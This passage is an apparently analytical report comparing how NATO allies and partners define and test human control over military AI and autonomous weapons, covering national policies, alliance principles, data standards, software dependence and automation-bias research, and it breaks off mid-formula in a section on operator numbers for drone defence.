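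The Cove argues that this policy doesn't yet tell a commander what standard to meet. Its article describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI and asks a legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australians deployed with coalition partners in practice follow whichever standard the partner built into the targeting tool. If so, the country that supplies the software can set the standard for its allies, whatever formulas they have published.

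The allies with the clearest published positions compare as follows:

| Country | Formula | Where a person must decide | What it rules out | Status | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No fixed point | No category of autonomous weapon | Directive that binds the Pentagon | Not a party, but reviews weapons under its own policy |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Varies with the system and its use | Weapons without such involvement | Policy and internal rules | Applies |
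| France | Sufficient human control | Varies, but includes setting the operating framework | Lethal weapons completely outside human control and the chain of command | Policy | Applies |
| Germany | Meaningful human control | The decision over life and death | Lethal weapons outside meaningful human oversight | Policy and military guidelines | Applies |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control, judged in context | Possibly before launch | Weapons outside such control | Policy | Applies |
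| Japan | Human involvement | No fixed point | Lethal weapons without human involvement | Policy | Applies |
| Australia | Human judgement and accountability | Depends on the control model | No weapon by name | Policy that binds the defence department | Applies |

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, but Norway, Poland, South Korea and the other allies in the table are.

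The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons, but the Pentagon requires its own. Separate national reviews are a more serious problem for a coalition. States need not publish the results, so two allies could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition without knowing it. Article 36 also doesn't specify how much human control a weapon needs. A German lawyer who believes that international humanitarian law demands meaningful human control may reject a weapon that an American lawyer would approve.

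Software also changes after the review. Australia requires its personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on which stages of a weapon's life need a review. According to The Cove, it is unresolved whether a state needs to review a decision-support tool again when the supplier retrains or replaces the model. The American directive is more specific about weapons. It requires new senior reviews when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

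### One munition under four rules

Suppose an officer releases a loitering munition over a square of open country, ten kilometres on each side, for 30 minutes. Its software recognizes one model of enemy tank and can attack any it finds. The four governments would probably answer as follows, assuming that the attack otherwise complies with IHL:

| How the munition works | United States | Britain | France | Germany |
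|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer approves each tank on video | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The munition chooses, but the officer watches and can stop it | Allowed after two senior reviews | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Uncertain |
| The munition chooses and has no radio link | Allowed after two senior reviews | Depends on the limits and surroundings | Depends on the limits and surroundings | Probably not allowed |

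Under the American rules, "every tank of this model" is a general class of target, so a munition that picks tanks from that class counts as autonomous, whether or not an officer can stop it. Because it attacks rather than defends, it isn't exempt from the senior reviews. A version that can attack only with the officer's approval needs no senior review, but Scharre points out that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs one. Adding that mode would therefore trigger the reviews even if the officer never planned to use it.

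British officials would ask whether the human involvement in using an autonomous munition suited the situation. Limits on the area, time and target might be enough in a desert where only armies are moving. They would be harder to justify near a village, where the software might mistake a large farm vehicle for a tank. A radio link would strengthen the case for using the munition, but British policy doesn't require one.

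France would probably class the munition as partially autonomous, because it operates within a framework that its commander set. Officials would then have to decide whether its design, testing and operating limits gave people sufficient control. They could well reach the same answer as Britain, although France has a separate category for weapons it would ban and Britain relies on a single test.

Germany's answer is the hardest to predict. The officer has decided to attack tanks in that square, which might count as the human decision over life and death. The SMArt 155 shell supports this view, but it searches a much smaller area soon after firing, whereas the loitering munition might attack half an hour later, after refugees have entered the square. If the officer can't contact the munition by then, Germany would struggle to argue that a human has retained control at all times.

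If the munition searched only 500 metres for one minute, the four governments would probably agree more closely. It would then resemble artillery that some of them already use.

### Similar words, different weapons

The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings, not three crisp alternatives". It argues that all three rest on the same law, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The national positions overlap. Britain says human involvement must result in meaningful human control, and Germany agrees that the level of control depends on the circumstances. Under any of these formulas, officials could defend a weapon whose operator approves every target.

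The allies share less legal ground than The Cove's article suggests. The article cites Additional Protocol I as part of the standard behind all three formulas, but the United States is not a party to it. Customary law binds the United States to the core principles, though allies dispute some of the detail. International humanitarian law also has no express rule on whether a person must pick the target. Germany and the United States can therefore accept the same principles and still disagree about whether the law requires meaningful human control.

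The view that the formulas permit different weapons is more convincing for munitions that search for targets after launch. The United States could approve such a munition even if it had no radio link, while Germany would probably reject it. Britain and France could approve or reject it, and their published formulas don't give an ally enough information to predict which. The Lieber Institute places Britain closer to the United States than to Germany, partly because the British and US governments both prefer a flexible standard and regard existing law as adequate.

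Countries that build weapons together may have to settle these differences during design. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter that would operate alongside uncrewed aircraft, and France, Germany and Spain planned a similar system. If one partner requires approval for each target and another doesn't, the engineers could build every aircraft to the stricter rule. They could also let each country choose its own setting, but then an ally flying alongside would need to know which setting was in use.

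## Shared AI principles and technical standards, 2021 to 2026

Partners in a joint aircraft project could agree on one setting more easily if their governments already shared a rule on human control. Since 2021, however, allies have mostly agreed on general principles for all military AI and on data formats that let one country's sensors and weapons work with another's, rather than on such a rule.

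### NATO's six principles

In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO and its members committed to six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every kind of military AI, from a weapon to a program that schedules aircraft repairs:

| Principle | What members committed to do |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
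| Responsibility and accountability | Use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable, and have ways to review and verify it |
| Reliability | Define what each application is for, and test its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life |
| Governability | Allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, detect unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
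| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimize unintended bias in applications and data |

NATO's wording on judgment resembles the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NATO applies the word "human" to responsibility rather than judgment. A commander can be responsible for a strike without having chosen its target. For example, an officer who releases a munition to search an area for tanks is still responsible for what it hits.

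Governability may be less demanding than it looks, because it doesn't require a person to be able to switch the weapon off. A loitering munition with no radio link would arguably comply if it shut itself down on leaving its assigned area, even though its officer couldn't stop it when it started to circle a tractor. Reliability could rule out more, because it ties testing to "well-defined use cases". If engineers had tested the munition only in open desert, they would need to test it again before troops used it near a village. However, members can rely on their own certification procedures, so they don't have to convince an ally that the tests were good enough.

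NATO calls the principles a "baseline" and says they don't override members' existing commitments, so Germany can keep a stricter rule. A government with a looser rule may also have little to change, because three of the six definitions depend on what is "appropriate", which each government judges for itself.

The principles were also meant for private companies, with which NATO had struggled to establish its credibility. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), which draws on interviews with senior officials, describes them as partly an attempt to show these companies that the alliance was ethical and trustworthy. A statement of values may be enough to reassure an engineer considering work with NATO, but it is less help to an officer who has to decide whether to trust a target identified by an ally's software.

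At their Washington summit in July 2024, NATO's leaders endorsed a revised strategy that took account of generative AI, which produces text, code and images. They kept the six principles unchanged and put more effort into applying them. NATO now wanted an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI, a subject on which the 2021 strategy had made only brief suggestions, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). It also wanted members to commit to measurable steps through its defence planning process, which sets targets for the forces each country provides.

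By March 2024, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, DIANA, had 182 affiliated test centres in 28 countries, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026). But NATO was still trying to learn which testers and certification bodies had the necessary skills. It wanted allied facilities to be able to determine whether an application complied with the principles, but the revised strategy sets no pass mark, so two laboratories could find the same error rate in a program that recognizes tanks and disagree about whether it was reliable.

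### The missing certification standard

In October 2022 ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. The board's most important task was to write a certification standard that would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially on governability, traceability and reliability. When the board first met, on 7 February 2023, NATO expected the standard by the end of the year.

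C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) reported that in late November 2023 David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, still expected the board to finish within weeks. It apparently didn't, since NATO's timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have a version for internal use, but an unpublished standard would do little to win the trust of companies or the public, which was one of the board's aims.

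NATO (2022) planned a "process standard", a type that normally covers how a team builds and manages a system rather than how well the system must perform. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued it, but members could choose whether to adopt it, so it would require less of governments than even a STANAG does. The leaders of NATO's AI projects would also assess their own compliance with the principles from time to time.

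NATO also told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That is sensible for a program that sorts satellite images, where a mistake usually wastes some of an analyst's time. It is riskier for a weapon, because a test that delays adoption may also find a fault.

### What the autonomy plan asks of members

At the same meeting in October 2022, ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan. NATO's published summary lists outcomes for members to work towards but gives no deadlines. Members should develop a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, adopt standards and doctrine for them, exercise with them regularly, and protect them from interference. They should also have "clear pathways" for introducing AI-enabled systems in line with the six principles and international law.

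One outcome in the summary comes close to the problem of a strike under three rules. Allies should be able to deploy systems that work together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". NATO therefore expects its members' systems to differ in how much they do alone. In NATO's standardization terms, the goal is compatibility, not commonality. Each ally keeps its own level of autonomy, and someone makes sure the systems work together. The summary doesn't specify who would do this or what should happen when two levels conflict.

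NATO promised to align its approach to lethal autonomous weapons with guiding principles that members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in 2019. These affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons and that the CCW is an appropriate place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. NATO would also apply its own six principles, including to any AI-enabled autonomous weapon.

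This spared NATO an argument between members that wanted new prohibitions and members that didn't. It also left the question to a forum that decides by consensus and includes Russia. The allies could have agreed on a stricter rule for themselves without Russia's consent, but the plan does not include one.

### The American declaration

In February 2023 the United States tried to build a wider group by unveiling a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November, 45 countries had joined, according to Wang in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. They included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so governments with quite different formulas for human control accepted the same text.

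States could agree to the declaration because it leaves them a lot of room. Under the text, reproduced with a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and states should take "appropriate measures" to ensure responsible use at the relevant stages of a system's life. For example, a munition that picks its own targets can fit within a human chain of command as long as a commander ordered its launch.

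The declaration's ten measures might have become more specific through practice. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met in the United States and planned three working groups, with Canada, Portugal, Austria, Bahrain and the host country as chairs, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). But Just Security reported that the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. Allies could still follow the ten measures, but they no longer had the meetings where they might have compared how they did so.

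### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are also open to companies, researchers and campaigners. Each summit produced a document without legal force. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, compared their support:

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
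|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February 2026 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later reached 45. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, along with Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. The NATO members not on the list are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

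Poland and the three Baltic states had also just left, or were leaving, the Ottawa Convention on landmines, which suggests that governments afraid of Russia were avoiding new limits on their weapons. But Finland was leaving the convention too, and it endorsed the REAIM document. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, offers another explanation, that governments unsure of their relationship with Washington found it hard to sign a statement of principle that a great power might oppose. This fits Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, but it doesn't explain why Romania, in a similar position, signed.

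REAIM (2026), the document that these countries declined, is undemanding and only "invites" states and others to follow its recommendations. The most relevant recommendation is that decision-support software should support human judgement and not replace it. Under the document, the right degree of human involvement depends on the operation, the task, the system and its risks, and on human factors such as training and fatigue. This is close to Britain's context-appropriate involvement. The mention of fatigue is useful because an officer who has approved targets all night may still be in the loop but give each new target little thought.

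The document also recommends that states review new weapons for legality, link each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails and report incidents. It suggests they consider digital forensics, which could help investigators reconstruct what a system did. A good log could show an ally afterwards whether anyone had approved a strike. The document encourages states to share their policies and methods of legal review where national security allows, but it doesn't recommend that they share logs with allies.

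A commission that advised the summits made five core recommendations in its September 2025 report. RSIS found that the A Coruña document left out three of them: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. A permanent forum might have given allies a regular place to question one another's practice. By late February 2026, nobody had said whether there would be a fourth summit.

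### How SAPIENT connects different makers' equipment

Allies made more progress on the equipment that stops small drones. A base may need a radar to spot a drone, a camera to identify it, and a jammer or gun to bring it down, and may buy each from a different company. Linking ten products directly to one another takes 45 custom connections, but with a common message format each product needs only one.

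Britain's Ministry of Defence developed such a format, called SAPIENT. It links autonomous sensors to effectors, the military term for things that act on a target, such as jammers or missiles. Each sensor analyses its own data and reports what it finds in the shared format. Central software combines the reports and can direct another sensor to look more closely or pass a target to an effector. A company can improve its radar without consulting the jammer's maker, as long as the message format stays the same.

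The defence minister Al Carns told Parliament that security forces had already used SAPIENT in operations, including at NATO's 2025 summit in The Hague, the UK Defence Journal's George Allison reported. Carns added that a British office had mapped the British and NATO standards for uncrewed systems and was preparing to recommend which ones to enforce in all future development. Britain was also helping a NATO group on small drones agree on equipment standards, training and a shared vocabulary. Separately, NATO's communications agency connected about 70 sensors, jammers and other counter-drone systems in a live exercise hosted by the Dutch defence ministry, and planned to use the results to choose common standards, according to *NATO tests counter drone technology during interoperability exercise*.

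A SAPIENT sensor sends its conclusions without the raw data behind them, which saves bandwidth but means recipients can't see the evidence. Link 16, an older data link, has the same weakness. A radar can share an aircraft on Link 16 only after confirming it, and it discards the echoes it can't identify. Combining those echoes with another country's data might reveal a target that neither radar could find alone, according to *NATO’s digital arsenal*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Raw data would also let an ally's officer, given enough time, check whether a "hostile" label was right.

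### The counter-drone declaration and AUKUS

In March 2026 the United States and Britain signed a declaration of intent to establish common data standards for counter-drone systems. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, runs a marketplace where government buyers can find equipment. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026) reported that the task force planned to enforce the standards by requiring systems entering the marketplace to comply with them. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hoped to bring in five more countries within weeks, and to let up to 25 countries buy from the marketplace by that summer.

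A declaration of intent has little legal force, but a company that ignores this one could lose access to a large group of customers. That gives manufacturers a clearer reason to comply than NATO's six principles do. The standards cover the data that systems exchange, but not who may order a jammer to switch on or a gun to fire. Scher didn't say in the announcement whether they will be based on SAPIENT.

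Australia, Britain and the United States have also exchanged AI models under their AUKUS security partnership. In a trial at Upavon in southern England in April 2023, drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and track military vehicles. The British government said the countries swapped models during the trial, and that engineers retrained some models while the drones were in the air.

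The trial showed that one country's drone can use another country's software to recognize targets. It also showed how quickly a legal review could go out of date, since a drone approved in the morning could receive a retrained model from an ally by noon. The machines found and tracked vehicles without attacking them, so the trial didn't test whose permission an attack would need.

### What the Ankara summit promised

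NATO's leaders announced the Drone Edge initiative in Ankara in July 2026. Members would invest more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones and train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. A NATO marketplace would offer counter-drone systems that the alliance had tested and found compatible.

The summit's final declaration, NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), was less specific. The leaders wrote that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". The cloud would be a shared computing system for military data. ECFR understood the leaders to have promised interoperable drones and AI models too, but the declaration applies the word "interoperable" only to the cloud. The firmer commitment on drones is the marketplace, which covers counter-drone systems.

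Neither text mentions human control. Training many more operators suggests that governments expect people to stay involved, but it doesn't show whether those operators will steer each drone, approve its targets or supervise twenty drones at a time.

Under a plan from the previous year's summit, NATO members aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The plan also calls for NATO "standards of approval" so that one country can trust a product that another has tested. In March 2026, a NATO test range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first trials. If members accept one another's results, the range could be used to test how operators control a drone as well as whether it flies.

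### Who controls the software

Countries can each write their own software if they share only a message format, but if they share the software itself, someone has to maintain it, approve changes and decide who gets the next version. ECFR argues that whoever defines the standards for such software will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

Its main example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software that lets drones from different makers run on a common foundation. Operators can use it to add new sensors, weapons or algorithms to drones they already own. The software is nominally open source, meaning that anyone should be able to read and change the code. But the US Air Force manages the updates and distribution, and developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code.

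This could leave a European government unable to verify what its own drones can do. Suppose Germany buys a drone because it cannot attack without an operator's approval, and an update then adds a mode that lets it do so. German officials might learn of the new mode only if the Air Force told them or they found it in testing, and they would need American cooperation to remove it.

American law adds another form of control through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern exports of American military technology and cover parts of the software. When Britain and France gave Ukraine their Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, Ukraine at first could not use them against targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval. The United States could therefore stop a strike with European missiles, much as its codes had once kept allied troops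 from using American nuclear warheads.

The missile case is better evidence than the drone software because the United States actually used its control over the missiles, while the complaint about hidden code comes from two companies that may have to compete with American suppliers. Still, European governments have already seen a sudden refusal, when Washington suspended intelligence and military help to Ukraine in March 2025.

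NATO has also bought American software for its own headquarters. In April 2025 it announced that it had acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is used for targeting and intelligence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), which cites the announcement, proposes designing military AI so that a state can replace a supplier's model and keep authority over decisions. That would help if a supplier withdrew its model or changed the terms. NATO might find it harder to replace the rest of the system, because by then its staff would have trained on it and members would have connected their own networks to it.

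Maven also matters for human control because it helps determine what officers see. If NATO planners from a dozen countries work from the same ranked list of targets, the settings behind that list affect all of them, whatever their governments require before a strike. European governments also relied on American choices when they bought weapons. According to the Estonian research institute ICDS (2026), they assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would keep complying with the principles both sides had accepted.

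Dependence on American software has to be weighed against the problems of having no common software. European armies, and sometimes different services of the same army, use command systems that can barely exchange data. ECFR contrasts them with Ukraine's Delta system, which connects sensors, weapons and units from every service and manufacturer. Ukrainian commanders can use it to direct artillery, drones and air defences, and to evacuate the wounded. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who heads the American counter-drone task force, called the lack of common data standards "a significant barrier" to using the best technology. On this view, allies should adopt the American software because it already exists, and a European alternative might not be ready for the next war.

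ECFR accepts that fragmentation is costly but thinks losing control could be worse. It doesn't quantify either, so the comparison is a judgement about risk, as the Cold War estimates of waste in NATO procurement largely were. Which is worse probably depends on whether the United States joins the war. If it does, shared American software would be a large advantage. If it opposes the war or stays out, the same software could stop working when European forces need it most.

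ECFR prefers common software whose code every participating government can read, with a multinational authority to certify and distribute it. ECFR compares this to Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt but no single company controls. Under the proposal, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine would build their own if the United States refused.

Open code would make it easier to confirm that a drone waits for an operator's approval, because engineers can read that instruction. It would help less with target recognition, which relies on a trained model. The model's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that engineers can't interpret just by reading them, so allies would still have to test it and agree on which mistakes were acceptable.

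### What a member must do, and who checks

The agreements that deal with human responsibility do little to change what a member may field or do, and other members can rarely check the results. The agreements about data do better on both counts:

| Agreement | Does it change what a member may field or do? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's six principles | Only if a government writes them into its own rules | Each government |
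| NATO's certification standard | No, since members may ignore it | NATO's project leaders, for NATO's own systems |
| Autonomy Implementation Plan | No, it lists outcomes to work towards | Nobody outside the member's government |
| Political Declaration | No legal duty | Nobody, since the joint process stopped |
| REAIM's Pathways to Action | No legal duty | Nobody outside the member's government |
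| US-British data standards | Yes, for equipment in the American marketplace | The American task force |
| NATO's network standards | Yes, for forces that join a NATO operation's network | Engineers, when a country connects |

The last of these comes from a digital strategy that NATO adopted in January 2026. Members are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it at home, but it becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks for a NATO-led operation. Forces assigned to NATO's supreme commander must also meet its interoperability standards. A government can still buy a command system that doesn't comply, but its troops may be unable to connect to their allies.

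The digital strategy uses much weaker wording about the six principles. In 2021, members committed to act in accordance with them, but under the strategy NATO is to promote and accelerate the use of AI "with consideration for" them. The strategy also plans to link sensors to weapons in a continuous flow of data, with software that predicts events and helps people decide. One of its measures of success is how much AI and automated decision support improve the effectiveness of operations, but it has no corresponding measure of how often people catch the software's mistakes.

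Network rules could support human control more than they do now. The strategy calls for standard data labels and access controls so that countries share information only as their policies allow. A label could also show that data may not be used for autonomous attacks. Allies would first have to agree on what the label meant, including whether a weapon still counts as autonomous when an officer is watching and can stop it.

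## Turning human control into a testable requirement

To build such rules into a network, engineers need measurable requirements, such as how many seconds an operator must have to decide and how quickly a weapon must stop when the operator orders it to. Words like "appropriate" and "meaningful" do not specify these.

### What NATO's researchers proposed

A research group at the NATO Science and Technology Organization spent four years on such questions and published its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in January 2026. The group included scientists from Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United States and Australia. The Americans took part even though their government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", according to Oktenli.

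Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* gives the working definition from the group's 2024 draft. People have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. Control in this sense is an ability, so an officer who never touches the controls can still have it, provided they knew enough to decide whether to step in and had time to do it.

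The researchers divided this ability into six dimensions:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action;
- the means to change the system's behaviour, either live or by setting limits beforehand;
- time to take in information, decide and act;
- an accurate picture of the situation;
- an understanding of the system's state and of how good its information is;
- the ability to predict what the system will do in its surroundings.

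Each dimension is a matter of degree. An operator with a perfect picture but only two seconds to act has little control, as does one with two minutes but a frozen video. A standard would therefore need a minimum for each dimension, because an acceptable average could include a failure in one of them. Without such minimums, the result is what diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons call "nominal human control", in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy and has little power to affect what the system does.

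The definition also allows commanders to exercise control in advance, since an enemy may jam the radio link or one person may have too many systems to watch. They can limit where, when and how a system acts, and set conditions under which it must abort. In one of the report's scenarios, an armed ground robot operates in a tunnel, where a radio link could easily fail. Before sending it in, someone would have to decide what it should do if it met a wounded soldier trying to surrender.

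The report describes 17 methods of keeping control, from design guidelines to measures of operators' awareness and organizational training, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. It also presents a "bowtie" model of how these methods fit together, which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) had developed in an earlier book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model connects operators and their machines with organizations, societies, Earth and space, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. This scope is much broader than a purchasing officer needs to check whether an abort button works.

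The group recommends designing systems around their users, involving them early, and considering human control throughout a system's life. It found no single solution that suits every system. Allies can use its six dimensions to compare their systems, but they still have to decide how much of each is enough.

### Filling in the blanks

The group's draft included sample requirements of the kind engineers put in a contract. One is that a system "shall" provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and act. The square brackets mark a blank that each project must fill with a measurable value and a test. The value might be "four seconds" for missile defence and "two minutes" for a loitering munition.

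None of the six dimensions covers what happens after a strike. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, includes accountability as one of five parts of control, and investigators can't hold anyone to account without records. With logs added, a standard might contain requirements like these:

| Requirement | What allies would have to specify | A possible test | What the test could miss |
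|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | The largest area, the longest search, and what the weapon does when it reaches either limit | Fly it to the boundary while jamming its navigation | Civilians who enter the area after launch |
| Limits on target type | Permitted targets and an acceptable rate of false matches | Show it targets, decoys and civilian vehicles in varied weather | Objects that the testers didn't think of |
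| Operator understanding | What an operator must be able to predict | Pause a simulation and ask what the weapon will do next | The effects of fear and fatigue |
| Power to abort | The longest delay between the order and the weapon's response | Order aborts at random moments, some under jamming | Whether the operator would notice a reason to abort |
| Logs | Which events to record and who may read them | Ask another country's investigators to reconstruct a staged strike | Records that a government later withholds |
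| Retesting | Which changes require new tests | Repeat a fixed set of tests after each update | Changes in the enemy's equipment or behaviour |

The US Senate's draft defence bill contains versions of two of these, the power to stop a weapon and a record of how it selected targets.

Strict pass marks take many trials to verify. Suppose allies agree that an abort command may fail in no more than 1 percent of attempts. A weapon that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would still get through 299 trials without a failure about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is roughly 0.05. Testers would therefore want about 300 flawless trials before accepting that the weapon met the limit. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, they would want about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those of the trials.

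A software update can make much of this evidence obsolete. Boardman and McNeish recommend rapid retesting when engineers retrain or adapt a system, and a new assessment when it joins a larger network. The new assessment is especially important for allies because a drone and a munition from different countries may pass separate tests but fail when used together, for example if the drone sends targets faster than the munition's operator can review them.

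Britain and the European Union each have part of what an enforceable standard would need. Britain's JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", and its 2022 policy asks for "a clear and consistent articulation" of how people exercise control. An inspector could check whether a project team has written that explanation, but could not cite either phrase as grounds for rejecting a weapon that gives its operator only three seconds to decide.

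The European Defence Fund can refuse to pay for weapons that don't allow "meaningful" human control over strikes against humans, but its officials have to judge what "meaningful" requires. A weapon only has to allow this control, so a munition with an approval mode might qualify even if the army that bought it later turned the mode off. The condition also may not cover an attack on a tank with a crew inside, since it applies only to strikes against humans. If the fund replaced "meaningful" with measurable requirements, companies would have a financial reason to meet them.

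### Do people check the machine's advice?

An operator can have enough time, good information and a working abort button, and still approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call this excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment, is *algorithm aversion*.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Respondents saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most of the timed rounds, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change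 their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they deferred when the advice contradicted them. If half the suggestions were wrong, the advice would have contradicted the first answer only about half the time. If respondents changed their answers only in those rounds, they would have deferred in nearly half of them.

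People with the least background in AI switched answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the evidence for the drop comes from few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

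Other effects were modest. Harder pictures raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. Respondents who had correctly identified every practice aircraft switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got them all wrong.

Switching can be sensible. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and had good reason to want help. A more revealing measure is how often a switch corrected a mistake rather than introducing one. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake in about 50 percent of the switches they made after AI advice, no better than chance. Those with the most background did so in nearly 70 percent.

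Soldiers may do better than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both mistakes, perhaps because West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. But the comparison can't separate the effect of this teaching from other differences between the groups, such as the cadets' reasons for joining the army. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and they did so for a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

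Stakes and expertise seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. That is encouraging for militaries, although a doctor who checks a diagnosis usually has more time than an air defence crew.

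Better software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations has little reason to study the next one. Simply training operators to distrust the system wouldn't solve the problem, because distrust can also kill people. A Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado in 2003 after accepting their system's incorrect identification, but in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct one.

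A standard could measure how often operators accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject good ones. Examiners would plant wrong recommendations in a realistic exercise and count both kinds of mistake. If a crew caught 16 of 20 planted errors with 30 seconds for each recommendation, but only 6 of 20 with 5 seconds, allies would know how much the shorter time reduced the crew's ability to catch errors. They might still disagree about whether 6 of 20 was acceptable, but they would have a shared measurement to discuss.

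Logs could show whether crews took as long in combat. Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender recommended in Gaza. According to The Cove, Israel's military dismissed the figures in the original press report as baseless, and Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. An outside investigator with access to time-stamped records could have settled much of this dispute.

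### Forty drones in 100 seconds

Suppose a base detects 40 attack drones 5 kilometres away, flying towards it at 50 metres per second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. If an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each engagement, one operator can approve 20 in that time, so the base needs two operators to approve all 40.

Two operators would leave no margin, because their last approvals would come just as the drones arrived. A base would want to fire earlier. The number of operators it needs is

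N × t × v ÷ (D − d), rounded up,

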